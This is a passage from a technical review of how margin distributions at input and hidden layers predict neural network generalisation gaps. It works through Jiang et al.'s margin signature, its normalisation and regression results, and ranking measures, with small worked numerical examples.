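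The formula gives a negative number for a misclassified example. Jiang et al. drop these examples, mainly because they later take logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers. This makes no difference for a network that classifies all its training images correctly, but some of their networks have much lower training accuracy. If a network gets 70% of its training images right, its margin distribution leaves out the hardest 30%, so the distributions of two such networks can describe different sets of images.

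### The rescaling problem

The tiny network shows why hidden margins need a correction for scale. If we multiply the first layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10, the activations become (30, 40). The score difference is now 0.3h₁ + 0.4h₂ − 5, which is still 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and every prediction stays the same.

The gradient at the hidden layer is now (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The hidden margin is therefore 20/0.5 = 40, ten times what it was, but the input margin is still 2.

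To correct for this, Jiang et al. divide each layer's margins by a measure of how widely its activations spread. They compute the variance of each activation over the training set, add up these variances, and take the square root. They call the sum the *total variation*, but it is more descriptive to call it the total variance:

normalised margin = margin / √(sum of the variances of the layer's activations).

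A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across the whole image, so each filter has one activation at each position, and the calculation includes all of them.

Suppose the variances of h₁ and h₂ over the training set are 3 and 1 in the tiny network. The total variance is 4 and its square root is 2, so dividing the margin of 4 by this square root gives a normalised margin of 2. The rescaling makes the activations ten times as large, so their variances become a hundred times as large, 300 and 100. The total is then 400 and its square root is 20.

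| | Original network | Rescaled network |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 20 | 20 |
| Input margin | 2 | 2 |
| Hidden margin | 4 | 40 |
| Root of total variance | 2 | 20 |
| Normalised hidden margin | 2 | 2 |

The square root of the total variance is the typical (root-mean-square) distance between an example's activations and the average activations of the training set. A normalised margin of 2 means an example's activations are twice that distance from the boundary.

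The variance correction has less effect at the input. Networks trained on the same images, prepared in the same way, have the same total variance there, so their input margins are all divided by the same number. The correction matters more when the data differ. Mouton found that input margins in two of the eight PGDL tasks were about ten times smaller than in the others because those two use pixel values between 0 and 1.

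Total-variance normalisation undoes a rescaling only if the rescaling multiplies every unit in the layer by the same factor. Suppose we multiply the first unit's incoming weight in the tiny network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, leaving the second unit alone. The activations become (30, 4) and the gradient becomes (0.3, 4), so the hidden margin is about 5. The variances are now 300 and 1, and the square root of their sum is about 17.3. The normalised margin therefore falls from 2 to 0.29, although the network still computes the same function.

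Extreme rescalings of either kind may be rare in practice, since Jiang et al.'s regression is only slightly less accurate without the normalisation.

### How accurate the distance estimate is

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, compared the Taylor estimate with distances to actual points on the boundary. They trained a 12-layer network to distinguish ships from planes in CIFAR-10, using 200 numbers to summarise each image. They used several optimisation programs to search for the nearest point where the two classes tied. The programs can't guarantee finding the nearest point, but their results almost always agreed.

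The Taylor estimate of the distance to the boundary was too small. For images within 0.01 of the boundary, it was about half the true distance. For images farther away, the true distance was sometimes 20 times the estimate or more.

Misestimating every margin by the same factor would not harm a regression on logarithms, because halving every margin, for example, subtracts the same constant from every logarithm. An error that grows with distance from the decision boundary is more serious because it changes the shape of the margin distribution. Two networks whose true distributions differ mainly among the distant examples could then look much more alike than they are.

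The direction of the Taylor step was more useful than its length. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary moved each image in that direction until it reached the boundary, the distance was on average only 1.06 times the shortest distance they had found. This takes little extra computation, but for 7% of the images the path left the range of valid pixel values before reaching a boundary.

Their network was small and used a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so these errors may be larger or smaller in the networks of Jiang et al.

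### DeepFool as a check

One way to improve the estimate is to take the Taylor step, recompute the gradients at the new point, and repeat. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced this method in *DeepFool* to find *adversarial examples*, images changed so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough to change the predicted class. At each step, DeepFool estimates the distance to every other class and moves towards the nearest, so it doesn't assume that the class with the second-highest score is closest. It stops once the predicted class changes.

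In the example with score difference x² − 1, the first step goes from x = 3 to about 1.67, the second to 1.13 and the third to 1.01. The estimated distance rises from 1.33 to 1.87 and then to 1.99, close to the true value of 2.

DeepFool ends at a real point where the network predicts another class. The distance to that point can't be less than the true input margin, whereas the Taylor formula gives a distance without checking that there is a boundary there. But DeepFool can overestimate the margin because it takes whichever step looks best at the time, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't guarantee that it finds the nearest boundary point. On one CIFAR-10 network, the change DeepFool made to the image averaged 2.3% of the image's norm and took 1.1 seconds to find. A slower optimisation method averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image.

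The example with score difference 9 − x² shows one way the method can overestimate the distance to the boundary. The first step goes from x = 1 to x = 5, past the boundary at x = 3. The predicted class has changed, so the original method stops and reports a distance of 4 instead of 2.

Mouton modified DeepFool to measure margins. The modified version can step back after crossing the boundary, keeps pixel values within their valid range, and can take only a fraction of each step. With these smaller steps, it found closer boundary points on ten PGDL networks than a general-purpose optimiser did. Both methods end almost exactly on the boundary, so the shorter distance is the better estimate of the margin.

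Mouton then compared the Taylor estimate with this version of DeepFool on 20 networks, using 500 training images for each. Ten were convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the other ten were trained on CINIC-10, a larger set of similar images.

| | Taylor estimate of the average margin, compared with DeepFool |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks, input | too large for all ten |
| CIFAR-10 networks, first hidden layer | far too large for some, far too small for others |
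| CINIC-10 networks, input | close |
| CINIC-10 networks, first hidden layer | slightly too small |

For individual images, the two methods agreed when the margin was very small and tended to disagree more as it grew. This is expected, because a linear approximation describes the network well only near the example. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also found that the estimate worsens with distance, but the errors they found were generally in one direction. Mouton found errors in both directions, and these errors varied between networks trained on the same data, so a single correction factor could not remove them.

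Average margins can be less sensitive to approximation than individual distances. In an earlier experiment with small networks, Mouton found that average input margins from the Taylor formula showed nearly the same trends as those from a full search for the boundary. More exact distances also improved predictions of generalisation very little, at least for ordinary input and hidden margins.

Hidden-layer margins also take a lot of computation to measure. Images in most PGDL tasks have 3,072 pixel values, but the largest convolutional layers have about 512,000 activations. Mouton's DeepFool measurements for the 550 PGDL networks took about 14 days on one graphics processor, even with only 5,000 images per network and a single hidden layer. The hidden layer took about ten of those days.

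### When normalisation reverses the trend

Mouton also found a case where total-variance normalisation seems to do harm. He trained networks on MNIST with one hidden layer of 100 to 10,000 units. He kept the other training settings the same within each set of networks and used no regularisation. Nearly all the networks classified their training images perfectly, and the wider ones were more accurate on 5,000 images held out from training. If margins track generalisation, they should grow with width.

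As the networks got wider, their input margins grew but their normalised hidden margins shrank. Ranking the networks by normalised hidden margin would therefore have put the narrow, less accurate ones first. Without the normalisation, most of the decline disappeared, and beyond a certain width the hidden margins stayed roughly constant.

Mouton says the reason for the decline is unclear but suspects the normalisation, and the arithmetic supports him. All the margins in a layer are divided by the same number, the square root of the layer's total variance, so if the raw margins stay constant while the normalised ones shrink, the total variance must be growing. We would expect it to grow because it is a sum over units, and the widest layer has 100 times as many units as the narrowest. If the average variance per unit stayed the same, the square root of the total would be ten times as large in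 the widest layer.

Removing the normalisation doesn't solve the problem, because the raw margins also failed to keep growing with accuracy and have their own problem with width. We can see why width matters by widening the tiny network's hidden layer in two ways that don't change its predictions.

The first is to replace each hidden unit with four identical copies and divide their outgoing weights by four. The score difference is still 20, but the gradient now has four entries of 0.75 and four of 1. Its length is 2.5, so the raw margin doubles from 4 to 8. The total variance rises from 4 to 16, so its square root also doubles, and the normalised margin is still 2.

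The second is to add units that respond to the image but have outgoing weights of zero. Changing their activations does not affect the scores, so the raw margin remains 4. But if their variances add up to 12, the total variance again rises to 16, and the normalised margin falls from 2 to 1.

| | Raw hidden margin | Normalised hidden margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 4 | 2 |
| Four copies of each unit | 8 | 2 |
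| Extra units that later layers ignore | 4 | 1 |

The normalised margin is misleading when a layer has units that later layers ignore, and the raw margin is misleading when it has copied units. A real wide layer probably contains some redundant units and some that later layers hardly use, in unknown proportions, so neither measure is reliable for comparing layers of very different widths.

The reversal did not appear when Mouton repeated the experiment with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, averaging the normalised margins over all convolutional layers. Both the margins and accuracy grew with width. DEMOGEN also leaves less room for this kind of distortion, because its widths differ by a factor of two or four within each architecture, whereas Mouton varied the width of the MNIST networks by a factor of 100.

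Layers within one network differ in size too. In the standard-width version of the simpler DEMOGEN architecture, the first convolutional layer has 49,152 activations and the last few layers before the output have 3,072 each. A normalised margin of 0.1 need not mean the same thing in the first layer as in the later ones. Jiang et al. fit a regression to networks with known generalisation gaps and give each layer's margins their own coefficients, so they don't have to assume that margins are comparable across layers.

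## Jiang et al.'s experiment: predicting the gap from margin distributions

Jiang et al. (2018) trained 756 image classifiers, measured their margins at four layers, and fitted a formula that predicts the generalisation gap from these margins. The formula worked well in all three groups of networks. The networks also differed in training accuracy and training settings, so it is less clear how much of this success is due to the margins themselves.

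### The margin signature

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a network that classifies them all correctly has 50,000 margins at each layer. That is far too many numbers for a regression on a few hundred networks. Jiang et al. therefore reduce each layer's margin distribution to the five statistics that a box plot shows.

Three of them are quartiles. If you sort the margins from smallest to largest, a quarter of them lie below the first quartile (Q1), half below the median (Q2) and three-quarters below the third quartile (Q3). The other two are *fences*, which mark the ends of the distribution without its outliers. They depend on the interquartile range, IQR = Q3 − Q1:

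- The upper fence is the largest margin that is no greater than Q3 + 1.5 × IQR.
- The lower fence is the smallest margin that is no less than Q1 − 1.5 × IQR.

Suppose Q1 is 0.2 and Q3 is 0.4, so the IQR is 0.2. The cut-off for the upper fence is 0.7. If the three largest margins are 0.65, 0.69 and 1.8, the upper fence is 0.69, and the outlier at 1.8 does not affect it.

The cut-off for the lower fence is −0.1. The method drops misclassified images, so no margin is negative and the lower fence is the smallest margin in the layer. The cut-off is negative whenever Q1 is less than 60% of Q3. This is a little awkward, because Jiang et al. criticise the smallest margin as brittle and sensitive to outliers. They mention clipping the lower fence "because distance cannot be smaller than 0", which suggests that the cut-off was often negative in their networks too.

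Jiang et al.'s printed formula for the upper fence mistakenly has Q1 − 1.5 × IQR instead of Q3 + 1.5 × IQR. In the example above, no margin would satisfy the printed formula. Mostafa Elaraby's 2020 review of the paper, which accompanies a re-implementation, gives the standard definition. Mouton also uses Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, but takes that value itself as the fence.

Jiang et al. compute the five statistics at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers. The resulting 20 numbers are the network's *margin signature*. Jiang et al. use four layers even for 32-layer networks, so that signatures from shallow and deep networks have the same length.

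Jiang et al. also tried a signature made from the first five moments of the margins. It consists of the average margin, the square root of the average squared margin, and so on up to the fifth root of the average fifth power. A few very large margins can dominate the higher moments, which makes those moments hard to estimate reliably.

### From 20 numbers to a predicted gap

The predictor is an ordinary linear regression on the logarithms of the signature:

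predicted gap = b + a₁ log θ₁ + a₂ log θ₂ + … + a₂₀ log θ₂₀.

Here θ₁ to θ₂₀ are the 20 statistics. The constant b and the coefficients a₁ to a₂₀ minimise the total squared error on a pool of networks with known gaps. Because of the logarithms, doubling a statistic changes the prediction by the same amount whether it goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 1 to 2.

Jiang et al. chose a simple linear model because, they argue, a simple scheme should be able to find the relationship if margin statistics do predict generalisation. Yak, Gonzalvo and Mazzawi (2019) extended the approach to 13,500 networks trained on variations of a spiral dataset, and found that neural networks, with an R² of 0.965, predicted the gap better than the linear model.

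The regression has to be fitted to many networks with known gaps, so it is of little use to someone with one network and no test data unless coefficients fitted to other networks also work for theirs.

The main measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the gap that the regression explains:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the gaps and their mean).

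Suppose four networks have gaps of 5, 10, 15 and 30 points. The mean is 15, and the squared differences from it add up to 100 + 25 + 0 + 225 = 350. If the predictions are 7, 9, 16 and 28, the squared errors add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10, so R² is 1 − 10/350, or about 0.97. Predicting 15 for every network would give an R² of zero. Predictions of 25, 20, 10 and 10 would give an R² of about −1.64, because they are less accurate than always guessing the mean.

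A regression with 20 adjustable coefficients will find some pattern even in random numbers. With 216 networks and 20 statistics unrelated to the gap, it would still reach an R² of about 0.09 on average for the networks used in the fit. *Adjusted R²* corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) / (n − p − 1),

where n is the number of networks and p the number of statistics. For n = 216 and p = 20, the correction is small. An R² of 0.946 becomes 0.940.

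The second check is *ten-fold testing*. Jiang et al. divided each pool into ten parts, fitted the regression on nine of them, and predicted the gaps in the tenth. They did this once for each part and averaged the ten values of R². This held-out R² can be negative. According to Mouton, Jiang et al. shuffled the networks only once, so their results don't show how much the held-out R² depends on the split.

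### The three pools of networks

The first pool contains 216 nine-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The other two pools contain ResNet-32s, which have 32 layers and shortcut connections that carry activations past some of those layers. One has 216 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the other has 324 trained on CIFAR-100.

Within each pool, Jiang et al. trained networks with every combination of a few settings. *Weight decay* is a penalty on large weights, *dropout* switches off random units during training, and *batch normalisation* and *group normalisation* rescale activations inside the network.

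| | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 192, 288 or 384 channels | 1, 2 or 4 times standard | 1, 2 or 4 times standard |
| Normalisation | batch or none | batch or group | batch or group |
| Dropout | 0, 0.2 or 0.5 | not varied | not varied |
| Weight decay | 0, 0.001 or 0.005 | 0, 0.002 or 0.02 | 0, 0.002 or 0.02 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 or 0.001 | 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 |
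| Data augmentation | yes or no | yes or no | yes or no |
| Runs per combination | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Networks | 216 | 216 | 324 |
| Test accuracy | 60% to 90.5% | 83% to 93.5% | 12% to 73% |
| Generalisation gap (points) | 1 to 35 | 6 to 13.5 | 1 to 75 |

Everything else stayed the same within a pool. All the networks went through their training data 380 times in batches of 128 images, and the learning rate fell tenfold after every 100 passes.

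It is unclear whether the first pool includes networks trained on corrupted labels. Jiang et al. write that they trained some of these networks with 20% of the labels corrupted, but their list of settings doesn't include corruption. The listed settings account for all 216 networks (3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2), and their significance tests also match a pool of 216. The documentation for the released networks, *DEep MOdel GENeralization dataset (DEMOGEN)* by Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, doesn't mention corrupted labels either.

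One of their three example networks, the one with 55.2% test accuracy, was trained on corrupted labels. Its test accuracy and its gap of about 45 points are both outside the ranges given for the pool, so it probably wasn't part of the regression. Including such networks would have made the task easier, because corrupted labels produce large gaps that are easy to detect.

The other pools have smaller discrepancies. One caption gives 300 networks for CIFAR-100 instead of 324. An example ResNet for CIFAR-10 has a test accuracy of 61%, below the stated minimum of 83%.

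### How well the predictor did

The table below gives adjusted R² followed by held-out R². The last three rows are baselines that Jiang et al. took from earlier work.

| Predictor | Numbers per network | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full margin signature | 20 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Spectrally normalised output margins | 5 | 0.73 / 0.70 | not tested | not tested |
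| Input margins based on the Jacobian | 5 | 0.42 / negative | 0.20 / negative | 0.47 / negative |
| Large-margin loss | 4 | 0.35 / negative | 0.68 / negative | 0.74 / negative |

For the convolutional networks, the running text gives an adjusted R² of 0.96 for the full signature, but the table and a figure caption give 0.94. For the spectral baseline, the text gives 0.72 instead of 0.73.

The full signature's errors were 1.5, 0.4 and 1.6 in the three pools. Jiang et al. label these mean squared errors, but they are probably root-mean-square errors in percentage points. In the first pool, the Jacobian baseline leaves nearly ten times as much variation unexplained as the full signature, but its listed error is only about three times as large (5.0 against 1.5), as we would expect if these are root-mean-square errors.

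If so, the predictions were most precise for the pool with the lowest R². The CIFAR-10 ResNets had similar gaps, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so an error of 0.4 points leaves a larger share of the variation unexplained than an error of 1.6 points does for CIFAR-100.

The spectral baseline divides the output margins by the spectral complexity from Bartlett and colleagues' bound, and summarises the results with the same five statistics. Jiang et al. acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the bound was designed as a guaranteed upper limit, not an accurate estimate. They left this baseline out for ResNets because it isn't clear how to apply the bound to shortcut connections.

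The comparison is also uneven because the spectral baseline uses 5 statistics and Jiang et al.'s full method uses 20. With only the five statistics from the input layer, their method reached 0.77 / 0.73 on the same networks, only slightly better than the baseline's 0.73 / 0.70. Most of the advantage therefore came from measuring margins at hidden layers as well.

The Jacobian baseline is another approximation of the input margin, based on how fast all the class scores change with the pixels. It did much worse than Jiang et al.'s own input margins in the first and third pools, so the choice of approximation matters.

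The last baseline uses the loss that Elsayed and colleagues designed for training networks with large margins, computed at the same four layers. It has no normalisation, no logarithms and only one number per layer, so we can't tell which of these made it fail. A regression on four numbers from each of 324 networks should hardly overfit, yet R² fell from 0.74 to below zero on held-out networks. A few networks with extreme values could have caused this, but Jiang et al. don't discuss it.

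### Which parts of the predictor matter

Jiang et al. also changed their predictor one part at a time.

| Version of the predictor | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full signature | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| No logarithms | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| No normalisation | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
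| Moments in place of quartiles and fences | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Best four of the 20 statistics | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Best single statistic, at all four layers | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Input layer only | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.16 / 0.02 | 0.82 / 0.81 |
| First hidden layer only | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| Second hidden layer only | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.77 / 0.73 |
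| Third hidden layer only | 0.86 / 0.84 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.53 |

(An October 2018 version of the paper has some of these numbers in the wrong rows. It swaps the results for a single layer and a single statistic in the first two pools.)

In every pool, removing the logarithms hurt prediction more than removing the normalisation did. In Jiang et al.'s own test, leaving out normalisation lowered adjusted R² by only 0.02 to 0.05 and held-out R² by 0.02 to 0.07, although they write that margins can't capture the gap without proper normalisation.

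The logarithms may explain why. Multiplying all of a layer's margins by ten adds log 10 to each of its five logarithms. If the layer's five coefficients add up to zero, these additions cancel and the prediction stays the same. The regression can therefore remove the effect of a layer's scale without normalisation. It can't do this with only one number per layer, as with the large-margin loss, so normalisation may matter much more for simpler measures such as the average margin.

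The results for single layers differ so much between pools that nobody could have known in advance which layer to use. The third hidden layer was the best for both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 but the worst for ResNets on CIFAR-100, even though the two ResNet pools use the same architecture.

Jiang et al. conclude that margins at several layers are necessary to predict the gap. That is true of the CIFAR-10 ResNets, where the best single layer had a held-out R² of 0.33 and all four layers together had 0.81. But for CIFAR-100, the first hidden layer alone reached 0.94, almost as high as the 0.96 for all four.

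The four best statistics did nearly as well as all 20 in two of the pools. They were probably chosen using the same networks on which they were scored, which would make this result look slightly better than it is.

### One formula for several pools

Jiang et al. also combined the pools and fitted a single set of coefficients to each combination. They present these results as preliminary.

| Networks in the regression | Adjusted R² | Held-out R² |
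|---|---|---|
| Both architectures on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-32s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| All 756 networks | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Jiang et al. find it "perhaps surprising" that one set of coefficients works for both datasets and both architectures. This result is encouraging, but they fitted the coefficients to networks from every pool, so it doesn't test the regression on an unfamiliar architecture or dataset. A stricter test would be to fit the regression to the CIFAR-10 networks alone and then predict the gaps on CIFAR-100.

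A high R² for a combined pool can also hide poor predictions in one part of it. The gaps of the CIFAR-100 ResNets have a standard deviation of roughly 8 or 9 points, judging by the reported errors, compared with about 1.1 for the CIFAR-10 ResNets. If a predictor gave every CIFAR-10 ResNet their average gap, it would be useless for comparing those networks, but the combined R² would hardly change.

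### Larger margins do not always mean a smaller predicted gap

In the regression, a positive coefficient means that a larger statistic raises the predicted gap. The coefficients for the convolutional networks are more complicated than a simple rule that networks with large margins have a small predicted gap.

| Layer | Lower fence | Q1 | Median | Q3 | Upper fence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
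| Input | −0.002 | 0.46 | −1.60 | 2.41 | −1.29 | −0.02 |
| First hidden | −0.016 | 0.24 | −1.48 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Second hidden | −0.006 | 0.08 | 1.40 | −3.79 | 2.25 | −0.07 |
| Third hidden | 0.024 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.65 | −1.07 | −0.04 |

Twelve of the 20 coefficients are positive. The sums in the last column show how the predicted gap changes when all of a layer's margins grow by the same factor. Assuming natural logarithms and a gap expressed as a fraction, doubling every margin at the first hidden layer raises the predicted gap by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 3.5 percentage points. Doubling the margins at all four layers lowers the predicted gap by very roughly 6 points.

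These sums are small compared with the individual coefficients, so the predicted gap depends mostly on the shape of each margin distribution. For example, the second hidden layer has a large negative coefficient for Q3 and a large positive one for the upper fence, so the prediction depends strongly on the ratio of these two statistics and only weakly on their overall scale.

The coefficients for CIFAR-100 are more extreme. At the first hidden layer, they are 4.66 for Q1, −14.3 for Q3 and 9.95 for the upper fence. If Q3 rose by 1% and nothing else changed, the predicted gap would fall by about 14 points. In practice the other statistics would rise too, and the effects would largely cancel out.

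When statistics rise and fall together like this, a regression can often fit the data almost equally well with quite different coefficients, so we shouldn't read much into the sign of any one of them. Because the coefficients are large and have opposite signs, the formula's predictions could also be very wrong for new networks if the relationships between Q1, Q3 and the upper fence differ even slightly from those in the networks used to fit it.

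More accurate networks do often have larger margins. Among the three example networks from Jiang et al., the most accurate has larger hidden margins than the least accurate, but slightly smaller input margins. They also compare a ResNet with a test accuracy of 91.7% and a convolutional network with 87.2%, and the ResNet has larger margins, especially at the hidden layers. But these are a few chosen examples, and the high R² comes from a formula in which larger margins don't always predict a smaller gap.

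### Differences in training accuracy

Anyone who can measure margins on the training data already knows the training accuracy. If training accuracy varies between networks, part of the gap is known before anything is predicted.

Training accuracy varied between networks. The convolutional networks had test accuracies from 60% to 90.5%, so their gaps would have ranged from 9.5 to 40 points if they had all classified every training image correctly. The actual gaps ranged from 1 to 35 points. A network with a gap of 1 point can't have had a training accuracy above 91.5%, and the same reasoning gives a training accuracy of at most 74% on CIFAR-100. Training accuracies were low partly because Jiang et al. used heavy weight decay to produce small gaps.

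The CIFAR-10 ResNets varied less. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, found that 162 of the 216 had a training accuracy of at least 97%, which leaves a quarter below that level.

A predictor could therefore do well partly by detecting which networks had failed to fit their training data, and the lower fence may do this. When a network misclassifies many training images, its boundary probably runs through the middle of the data, so some correctly classified images will lie extremely close to it. If the network has fitted every image confidently, even the nearest one may be some distance from the boundary.

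Jiang et al. tested how strongly each statistic was related to the gap on its own. For the convolutional networks, the lower fence had the strongest relationship at every layer. Their test results imply that the lower fence at the input accounts for about 59% of the variation in the gap. This may be because the lower fence tracks training accuracy, but that is only a guess, since they don't report whether it does. It would be easy to check with the released networks.

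For CIFAR-100, the strongest single statistic was the upper fence at the first hidden layer, which accounted for about 78% of the variation in the gap. For the CIFAR-10 ResNets, four of the 20 statistics had no significant relationship with the gap. Jiang et al. suspect that the gaps in this pool weren't diverse enough.

Jiang et al. also used the regression to predict test accuracy directly. For this they left out the logarithms, which let them include the negative margins of misclassified images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNets, this version predicted test accuracy with a typical error of 0.2 points and the gap with an error of 0.6. Subtracting the predicted test accuracy from the known training accuracy would give the gap with an error of only 0.2 points, half that of the full signature with logarithms. So for these networks, using training accuracy along with the margins would have predicted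 the gap considerably better.

In the other two pools, predicting test accuracy and subtracting it from training accuracy would have given errors of 1.6 and 2.0 points, compared with 1.5 and 1.6 for the full signature.

The difference between predicting the gap and predicting test accuracy also matters when comparing the margin signature with other predictors. Zhang and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a system that learns from the training images to produce artificial ones. They predicted each DEMOGEN network's test accuracy from a single number, its accuracy on these artificial images. They then compared their results with Jiang et al.'s scores for the gap as if the two tasks were equivalent, which is wrong when training accuracy varies.

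| Predictor and target | Held-out R²: Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins, gap | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Margins, test accuracy | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Best GAN, test accuracy | 0.995 | 0.921 | 0.993 |

When both methods predict test accuracy, artificial images are clearly better in two pools, but margins are slightly better for the CIFAR-10 ResNets. Another advantage of the GAN method is that it hardly needs networks with known test accuracies. When Zhang and colleagues used accuracy on the artificial images directly as the prediction, without fitting anything, R² was still at least 0.928 in every pool. However, the method does not show which property of a network makes it generalise.

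### Repeat runs and a missing baseline

Jiang et al. trained each combination of settings two or three times, so the 756 networks cover only 108 distinct combinations in the first pool, 72 in the second and 108 in the third. They don't say whether they kept repeat runs together when they divided the networks into ten parts.

If Jiang et al. divided the networks at random, nearly every held-out network shared its combination with a network used for fitting. The chance of this is about 90% with two runs per combination and 99% with three. The held-out test would then mostly measure how well the regression predicts new runs of combinations it was fitted on.

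This probably didn't inflate the scores by much, because a formula with 21 adjustable numbers can't fit 108 combinations exactly. In the worst case, repeat runs would be exact copies, and the three pools would really contain 108, 72 and 108 networks. Recalculating adjusted R² with these numbers lowers it from 0.94 to 0.93 in the first pool and from 0.87 to 0.84 in the second, and hardly changes it in the third.

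A more serious problem is that Jiang et al. report no baseline that uses the training settings alone. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout all affect the gap, and they probably affect the margins too. A regression on the margins could therefore succeed only because the margins reflect the training settings, even if margins did not help predict the gap among networks trained in the same way. The earlier example with networks P, Q, R and S shows how this can produce a high R².

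One could test this by predicting each network's gap from its settings or from the average gap of its repeat runs. If runs with the same settings have similar gaps, both methods would predict well without using the margins. It would then be more useful to measure how much the prediction improves when the margins are added to the settings and the training accuracy. Neither Jiang et al.'s baselines nor their ablations measure this.

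The regression also needs many networks. Fitting 20 coefficients is reasonable with 216 networks, but when Mouton refitted the regression to the much smaller PGDL pools, it sometimes did far worse than guessing the mean.

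## Whether output margins rank networks correctly when training settings change

Margins may have predicted the gap in Jiang et al. (2018) only because they reflect the training settings. A stricter test is to change one setting at a time and check whether the measure and the gap change together. Jiang et al. (2019) ran this test on more than 40 generalisation measures, but measured margins only at the output.

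### Three ways to score a ranking

*Kendall's τ* compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of networks counts as right if the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap, and as wrong if it has the smaller one. Then

τ = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs.

Suppose we train eight networks, one for each combination of two learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and four batch sizes (how many examples each step uses). The last column lists a measure's value for each network.

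| Network | Learning rate | Batch size | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 32 | 8 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 64 | 9 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 128 | 10 | 1.1 |
| D | 0.1 | 256 | 11 | 1.3 |
| E | 0.01 | 32 | 18 | 2.3 |
| F | 0.01 | 64 | 19 | 2.1 |
| G | 0.01 | 128 | 20 | 2.4 |
| H | 0.01 | 256 | 21 | 2.2 |

The learning rates differ in 16 of the 28 pairs, and the measure ranks all 16 correctly. In the other 12, only the batch size differs, and the measure ranks six correctly and six incorrectly, which is no better than chance. So τ is (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57, which is higher than the τ of any real measure on CIFAR-10 in the 2019 comparison. A linear regression on this measure would have an R² of 0.91.

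The one-setting version of τ exposes the problem by computing τ only among networks that differ in a single setting, then averaging over all combinations of the other settings. Jiang and colleagues call the result for one setting ψ and the average over all settings Ψ. In the example, ψ is 1 for learning rate and 0 for batch size, so Ψ is 0.5. With more settings, a measure that tracks only one of them has a lower Ψ. In their pool, which varied seven settings, a measure that captured depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

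Suppose you know some of the training settings of two networks and want to guess which has the larger gap. The *CMI score* is how much information you gain by learning which has the larger value of the measure, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 100 (enough to be certain). In the example, the measure scores 25 if you know none of the settings and 0 if you know both learning rates. It scores 0 because you already know which gap is larger when the rates differ, and the measure is right only half the time when they are the same.

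Jiang and colleagues calculate the score with zero, one and two training settings fixed, and keep the lowest value. They can't fix all seven settings, because then no differences would be left to explain. The settings they leave free can still create a misleading link between a measure and the generalisation gap, so a high score doesn't prove causation. The score also ignores direction, so a measure that ranks every pair backwards gets the highest possible score.

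### A pool with a common stopping loss

The main pool in the 2019 comparison has 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), weight decay and width. With five repetitions and a run on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the comparison includes more than 10,000 networks.

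Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01, and discarded the few that never reached it. They had noticed that when every network trains for the same number of steps, some fit the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone can then predict the gap well. They criticised DEMOGEN because its networks differ in training error and final loss. They also objected that its networks do not vary in depth, and that some of the 2018 measures contain coefficients fitted to the networks themselves.

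They also left out data augmentation. Augmented networks often couldn't reach the stopping loss, and they generalised better, so any measure that reflected the training loss would have ranked them correctly just because their loss was higher. DEMOGEN includes both augmented and unaugmented networks.

Stopping every network at the same loss makes the test fairer, but it puts output margins at a disadvantage. The loss used here is cross-entropy, which with two classes is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with output margin m. A loss of 0.01 requires an m of about 4.6. Real margins vary around such a value, but networks with the same average loss can't have output margins on very different scales. Input margins can differ more because they also depend on how fast the scores change with the pixels.

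### How the margin measures scored

Jiang and colleagues summarised each network's output margins by the tenth percentile, the value that 10% of the training examples fall below. Since a measure should grow with the generalisation gap, they used the inverse of the squared margin. They also tested norms of the weights divided by the margin, the inverse of weight-normalised output margins.

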